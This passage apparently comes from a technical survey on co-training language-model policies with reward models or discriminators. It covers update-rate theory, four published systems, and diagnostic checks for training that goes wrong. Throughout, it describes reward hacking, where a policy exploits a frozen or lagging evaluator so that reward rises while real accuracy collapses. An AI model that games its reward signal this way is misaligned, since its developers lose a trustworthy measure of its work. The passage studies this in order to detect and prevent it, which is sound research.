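D²/(ηκ) + ηs²T/κ + V/(η²κ²)

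Here D is the initial distance from the target, κ is the strength of the pull towards it, s² measures the noise and its correlations, and V is the sum of the target's squared movements. A larger step reduces the errors from the starting point and from lagging behind the target, but increases the error from noise.

With κ = 1, s = 1 and a target that moves 0.001 per update, the best step size is about 0.013, and the bound on the typical error levels off at about 0.14. If the target moves ten times as fast, the best step size is about 0.058 and the bound levels off at about 0.30. A longer run does not lower either bound. Choosing the best step size requires knowing how fast the target moves and how large the noise is.

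Borkar's theorem requires step sizes that shrink to zero, which conflicts with tracking a moving target. A learner with step size 1/n averages all the target's past positions, so if the target moves at a constant speed, the learner covers only half the distance the target does.

Drift also conflicts with making the learner slow. In the worked example, suppose the learner's target rises by 0.0001 per update instead of staying at 1. With step sizes of 0.001 for the learner and 0.01 for the evaluator, and ignoring noise, θ trails the target by 0.09. Halving the learner's step size makes the evaluator faster relative to the learner, but increases the lag to 0.19. The pair tracks well only if the drift is slow compared with the learner and the learner is slow compared with the evaluator.

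Regret bounds need even less stability. Regret is the total loss over a run minus the total loss of some comparison, usually the best single set of parameters in hindsight. If the losses are convex and the gradients and parameters stay bounded, gradient descent with suitable step sizes keeps the average regret over T steps at most proportional to 1/√T, however the losses change. But if the labeling guidelines change halfway through, the best single reward model may be poor under both versions. Comparing against parameters that can change over time is more demanding, and a useful bound then requires a limit on their total movement.

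These bounds apply only to convex problems. The Bradley–Terry loss is convex if developers train only the reward model's final linear layer. A regret bound could therefore cover that layer while guidelines change, but not the policy trained against the reward model, because the policy's expected reward is not a concave function of its weights.

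## Setting update rates in language-model co-training and recognising failure

The theory gives no usable number for how many updates each model should get, so developers choose the rates by trial and error. Four recent systems that train a policy and an evaluator together use very different rates. One gives the evaluator extra updates, as the theorem would suggest, while two others limit its training.

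### Four systems and their update rates

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trains small language models on mathematics problems. Its reward model reads the question, a reference answer and the policy's answer, and estimates whether the policy's answer is correct.

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) describes R-AIRL, a system that starts from experts' worked solutions. A discriminator learns to distinguish sound reasoning from faulty, and the policy is trained to raise the discriminator's score.

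VARL is the system by Damani and colleagues that multiplies the reward from a test by a discriminator's score.

Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, train a model that adds chords to a live melody. The policy in their system, GAPT, is a transformer trained with PPO. It generates one token at a time, as a language model does, though its output is chords rather than language. The discriminator compares these chord sequences with those in a dataset.

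| System | Evaluator's learning rate ÷ policy's | Evaluator updates per policy update | Product | Other stabilisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper | No separate rate given | 1 | 1 if the rates are equal | Reward model trained beforehand; a rule checks its new training pairs |
| R-AIRL | 2 | 3 | 6 | 250 warm-up steps for the discriminator; buffer of the last 50 batches; clipped rewards |
| VARL | 1 | 1, or 0 while its accuracy is 80% or more | 1 or 0 | 20 warm-up steps; buffers of recent and older answers; trains only on answers that pass the test |
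| GAPT | 180 | 1 in 5 for 200 steps, then about 1 in 30 | 36, then about 6 | Softened labels; KL penalty; entropy bonus |

As with the 2017 GAN experiments, multiplying the ratio of update counts by the ratio of learning rates gives a crude measure of how fast the evaluator moves relative to the policy. By this measure, GAPT's discriminator could move about 12 times as far as the policy over the whole run, even though it made only 67 updates during 1,000 policy updates, because its peak learning rate was much higher. The products are not comparable between systems, because the networks differ in size and design, but they show that the number of updates alone can be misleading, as the learning rates alone were in the GAN experiments.

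### Results of co-training

Cooper gives the clearest comparison of co-training with a frozen reward model. When Hong and colleagues kept the reward model fixed, the policy's accuracy on the MATH500 problems collapsed around step 120, while its average training reward jumped to nearly 1. With co-training, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy rose to 58%. Across five benchmarks, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 58.0% with co-training and about 29% with the frozen reward model. (The paper prints 38.9% for the frozen model, but that is not the average of the five scores it lists.) Co-training prevented the collapse but scored only half a point higher than the simpler method of training on a rule-based answer checker with no reward model, which averaged 57.5%.

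Accuracy on a fixed set of answers is a poor guide to whether the current policy has found a weakness in the reward model. The co-trained reward model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark stayed close to 89.7% throughout, which Hong and colleagues take as evidence that it was stable. But the frozen reward model scored 89.4% on the same benchmark, and the policy still exploited it.

It is also unclear whether Cooper works because the reward model keeps up with the policy. Each new training pair consists of a policy answer that the rule-based checker accepts and a version of it that another language model has rewritten to be wrong. The reward model does not train directly on the policy's own wrong answers. Extra training on pairs made from the starting policy's answers might have helped as much, but the experiments do not test this.

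At least one of R-AIRL's three versions did better than ordinary fine-tuning on the experts' solutions in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset. The discriminator scores the reasoning once at the end, every 15 tokens or at every token, depending on the version. On grade-school mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B reached 85.8% with one score per answer but only 38.4% with a score for every token. Both versions gave the discriminator three updates per policy update, so the extra updates did not prevent the failure. Fanconi and colleagues attribute the failure to misjudged tokens, which make the policy's reward noisier.

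VARL raised bug-fixing accuracy from 50% to 65% while keeping edits about as small as human programmers'. In story writing, it raised the win rate against human-written stories from 2% to 22%.

GAPT addresses a different form of reward hacking. Without the discriminator, the policy scores well on harmony by repeating a few safe chords. Adding the discriminator raised a diversity measure from 20.8 to 26.6, close to the 27.9 of real music, and slightly improved harmony. The gain in diversity was consistent across three random seeds.

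### Why some developers speed up the evaluator and others slow it down

Fanconi and colleagues explain, as the theory would suggest, that a discriminator updated only once per policy update is under-trained relative to the policy, so its rewards are noisy and easier to exploit. Extra updates let the discriminator catch up before the policy changes again.

Wu and colleagues worry about the opposite problem, that a discriminator that improves too quickly will reject everything the policy writes and give it no useful indication of which outputs are better. VARL's accuracy threshold is also meant to prevent this.

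The severity of this second problem depends on how the system turns the discriminator's output into a reward. Let D be the probability the discriminator gives that an answer is real. VARL uses D itself, GAPT uses −log(1 − D), and R-AIRL uses the log-odds, log(D/(1 − D)). Suppose a winning discriminator gives two answers probabilities of 1% and 2%. The rewards differ by about 0.01 in VARL and GAPT, but by 0.70 in R-AIRL. Probabilities of 41% and 59% have about the same difference in log-odds, but VARL's rewards for them would differ by 0.18. R-AIRL also uses GRPO's division by the group's spread, so its policy updates do not shrink when the discriminator is winning. This may partly explain why R-AIRL can give its discriminator extra updates while VARL and GAPT restrain theirs, though none of the papers tests this explanation.

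When a discriminator wins outright, the problem under Borkar's theorem is with the best response (A4) rather than the timescale ratio. If real and generated answers are perfectly separable, the best response is infinite, as with separable preferences. Slowing the evaluator limits how far it moves towards that infinite response. Penalising its weights or slope makes the best response finite, so a fast evaluator can follow it. GAPT's softened labels, which set targets slightly below certainty, also keep the best scores finite.

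The convergence theorem does not cover runs that switch the evaluator's updates on and off. It assumes that the evaluator has a single best response to a fixed policy, but VARL stops updating its discriminator when it is right at least 80% of the time, so any discriminator that accurate is a resting point. While updates are off, the policy can learn to exploit the frozen discriminator until its accuracy falls below 80%.

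After the first 200 steps, GAPT updates the discriminator only if the adversarial reward has averaged more than 1 over the last three policy updates. A reward of 1 corresponds to a discriminator score of 63%. If the policy matched the data perfectly and the discriminator scored everything at 50%, the reward would be 0.69, and the discriminator would stay frozen until the policy had pushed its score well above 50%. VARL's discriminator would keep training even when it scored everything at 50%.

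### What the ablations settle

The ablations in these four papers vary things other than the update ratio, so they do not show which ratio is best. Several of them suggest that what the evaluator is trained on matters a great deal. In R-AIRL, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 31% when every expert solution counted as good and every policy solution as bad, and 56% when policy solutions that reached the expert's answer also counted as good. In a similar model, varying the limits on the reward only moved accuracy between 52% and 58%. When VARL's discriminator read whole stories instead of summaries, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the policy's stories swung widely during training. In GAPT, giving the discriminator the melody as well as the chords reduced diversity from 26.6 to 23.5, perhaps because the discriminator could memorise the training pairs.

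*UniGame* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a related system, does vary the learning rates. It fine-tunes a model that can both generate images and answer questions about them. A small network called the perturber alters the model's internal representation of an image to make the model answer wrongly, and the model learns from the resulting images. The perturber is an adversary rather than an evaluator, but according to the theory it should be the fast player, because it is trained to raise the loss that the model is lowering.

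They tried nine ratios, with the perturber's learning rate between 25 and 809 times the model's. A ratio of 250 worked best, giving 83.4% accuracy on a set of questions about images, compared with 79.5% for ordinary fine-tuning. But each time they raised the perturber's rate they lowered the model's, keeping the product of the two near 10⁻⁷, so the improvement may come as much from a good learning rate for the model as from the ratio. The same ratio is also unlikely to work best for a reward model, because the perturber has only about 2 million parameters.

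Training went wrong at other settings. When the perturber trained for long stretches, its attacks succeeded before the model could adapt, and the two then oscillated. When the perturber became too strong, the altered images stopped looking realistic and the model got worse at ordinary images. The researchers recommend short turns for each side, which the adversarial process reward models described earlier also used.

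The closest evidence for a reward model that imitates human judgement comes from Ackermann and colleagues, who found that more frequent retraining made results worse. However, the critic resets that came with the retraining may have caused this.

### A failure trace from market data

Bismuth, Mohl and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading*, recorded what happened to the generator and the critic as co-training went wrong. The generator produces streams of the messages traders use to place and cancel orders for one company's shares. It first learns to predict the next token, as a language model does, and then trains against a critic that learns to tell generated streams from real ones.

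They measured the critic's discrimination by the probability that it scores a random real stream above a random generated one, so 0.5 is chance. They measured realism separately, by how far the generated streams differed from real ones on 21 market statistics, such as the gap between buying and selling prices. The critic's scores played no part in this measure. Three pilot runs of 50 steps followed the same course:

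| Stage | Critic's discrimination | Error on market statistics, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| First step | 0.62 | No change |
| Steps 15–20 | Falling | 16% to 22% lower |
| Steps 20–25 | 0.51 | Starting to rise |
| Later, up to step 50 | Recovers to 0.64 | Back to about the starting level in two runs, 25% higher in the third |

A developer who watched only the critic could misread this run in two ways. The generator was already past its best at step 25, when the critic could no longer tell real streams from generated ones, a sign of success in a GAN. The generator's realism had been getting worse by the end of the run, although the critic was then telling the streams apart slightly better than at the start, which might suggest that it had recovered.

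Bismuth and colleagues conclude that the generator had begun to exploit the critic. Under the theory, this could happen in two ways. The critic may have updated too slowly, so that the generator overshot before the critic's scores adjusted. Or the critic may have been unable to detect the problem, in which case more updates would not have helped.

There is some evidence for each. The researchers estimated each generator update by trying small random changes to its parameters. When they tried 32 or 64 changes per step instead of 16, with the same total number of generated streams, the best checkpoint came at a median of step 15 instead of step 20. Their explanation is that better estimates let the generator raise the critic's score faster, while the critic still received the same number of updates. This is consistent with the critic being too slow, but each setting had only three runs, and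 the final realism was about the same.

The second explanation fits one of the market statistics. Even in the checkpoints the researchers selected as best, the error in the gap between buying and selling prices was 34% larger than before co-training. That gap depends on all the orders waiting in the market, but the critic receives only the messages.

For their main experiment, they stopped training after 30 steps and used the market statistics to choose a checkpoint from each run. The chosen checkpoints came from steps 10 to 20 and reduced average error by 17.6% on later months of data. Fanconi and colleagues likewise kept the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy. Both results come from checkpoints selected during training, so they are not evidence that the pair converged.

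### Checks before a full run

None of these papers reports the following sequence of checks. It is an inference from the theorem's assumptions and from the failures above.

1. Freeze the policy and train the evaluator on fresh answers from it. Its loss on held-out answers should level off, and its scores should stop growing. If the scores keep growing, the evaluator probably has no finite best response and needs a penalty or softened labels.
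2. Repeat this from a different random start. Compare how the two evaluators rank answers to the same prompt, because two sets of weights can differ and still produce the same scores. If the rankings disagree by more than the evaluator's ordinary fluctuations, the policy's training will depend on which solution the evaluator happens to find.
3. Measure how quickly the evaluator adapts. Let it settle on one policy checkpoint, switch to answers from a later one, and count the updates until it has closed most of the gap.
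4. Set the policy's pace so that it changes little during that many evaluator updates. One can lower the policy's learning rate or give the evaluator more updates per policy update.

The first three checks should cover both the starting policy and a late one, because an evaluator often adapts more slowly as the policy improves. A short pilot run can supply the later checkpoints.

Suppose the third check shows that the evaluator needs about 230 updates to close 90% of a gap, which means that it removes about 1% of its remaining error per update. If its best response moves steadily as the policy trains, the evaluator trails by

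q / (1 − q) policy updates, where q = 0.99ᵏ

and k is the number of evaluator updates per policy update. The lag is 99 policy updates for k = 1, about 33 for k = 3 and about 9 for k = 10. Whether 33 is acceptable depends on how much the policy changes in that time. To find out, one can let an evaluator settle on a checkpoint from 33 updates earlier and see whether it still ranks the current policy's answers correctly. During a sudden change, such as an exploit that spreads in 20 updates, it probably would not.

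Extra updates either reuse the same labels, which the evaluator may memorise, or require new ones, which someone has to provide.

The pair can fail to converge even when the evaluator passes all of these checks. In the ridge game, the evaluator settles whenever the learner is frozen, but the pair spirals outwards if the evaluator is less than twice as fast as the learner. The checks also do not test whether the policy would settle against an ideal evaluator. Short pilots at two or three ratios are therefore worth running before starting a long run.

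### Signs to watch during the run

Three measurements are worth taking regularly. The first is the evaluator's accuracy on fresh, held-out answers from the current policy. Cooper's frozen reward model shows why a fixed benchmark is not enough. The second is whether rewards, accuracy or features such as answer length oscillate. The third is answer quality, measured without the evaluator, for example by human ratings or a stricter test.

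The meaning of the other measurements often depends on the third. Fanconi and colleagues note that accuracy near 50% is a good sign only if the policy is also solving more problems. The table extends this to other signs of trouble when the evaluator is a discriminator.

| Sign | If independent quality is rising | If it is flat or falling |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy falls towards 50% | The policy's answers are becoming more like the real ones | The discriminator is too slow or cannot detect the problem |
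| Accuracy stays near 100% | Its scores still distinguish better answers from worse ones | Its rewards have probably become too flat or too noisy to help |
| Accuracy falls and then recovers | The discriminator has caught up with a new kind of answer | It can detect the policy's answers again, but its rewards are not improving them |
| Reward rises sharply | The policy may have learned something useful | The policy is exploiting the evaluator |
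| Answer length or another feature swings | The pair may be spiralling in towards an equilibrium | The evaluator is too slow or relies too heavily on that feature |

A reward model that predicts correctness or human preferences should stay well above 50% accuracy unless the answers it compares are about equally good. If its accuracy drops, the policy has probably moved to answers that the reward model cannot judge reliably. One should compare its accuracy with how often two people agree about the same answers, since that agreement may also fall as the answers improve.

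One can test whether an evaluator is lagging by pausing the run, copying the evaluator and training the copy to convergence on answers from the current policy. If the copy is much more accurate than the original on held-out answers, the original was behind and needs more updates or a slower policy. If the copy is no better and the quality of the answers is still falling, the evaluator lacks the information or capacity to detect the problem. In the market-data runs, this test at step 25 could have shown whether the critic discriminated no better than chance because it was lagging or because it lacked information or capacity.

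The test for oscillation is to restart from a recent checkpoint with twice as many evaluator updates per policy update. If the oscillations shrink, the evaluator was probably too slow. If they become faster but no smaller, as in the Dirac-GAN, the evaluator probably lacks curvature, and a penalty is more likely to help. If they hardly change, the cause may be the policy's own training or a feature that the evaluator overvalues. In VARL, replacing whole stories with summaries made training more stable.

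The independent measure becomes less independent if developers use it to choose checkpoints. In the three market-data pilots, the selected checkpoints had 19.4% less error on the data used to choose them but 17.5% less on later data. This difference is small, but it would grow as developers compare more checkpoints and settings. Developers can avoid the problem by keeping a final test set that they don't use for any of these decisions.
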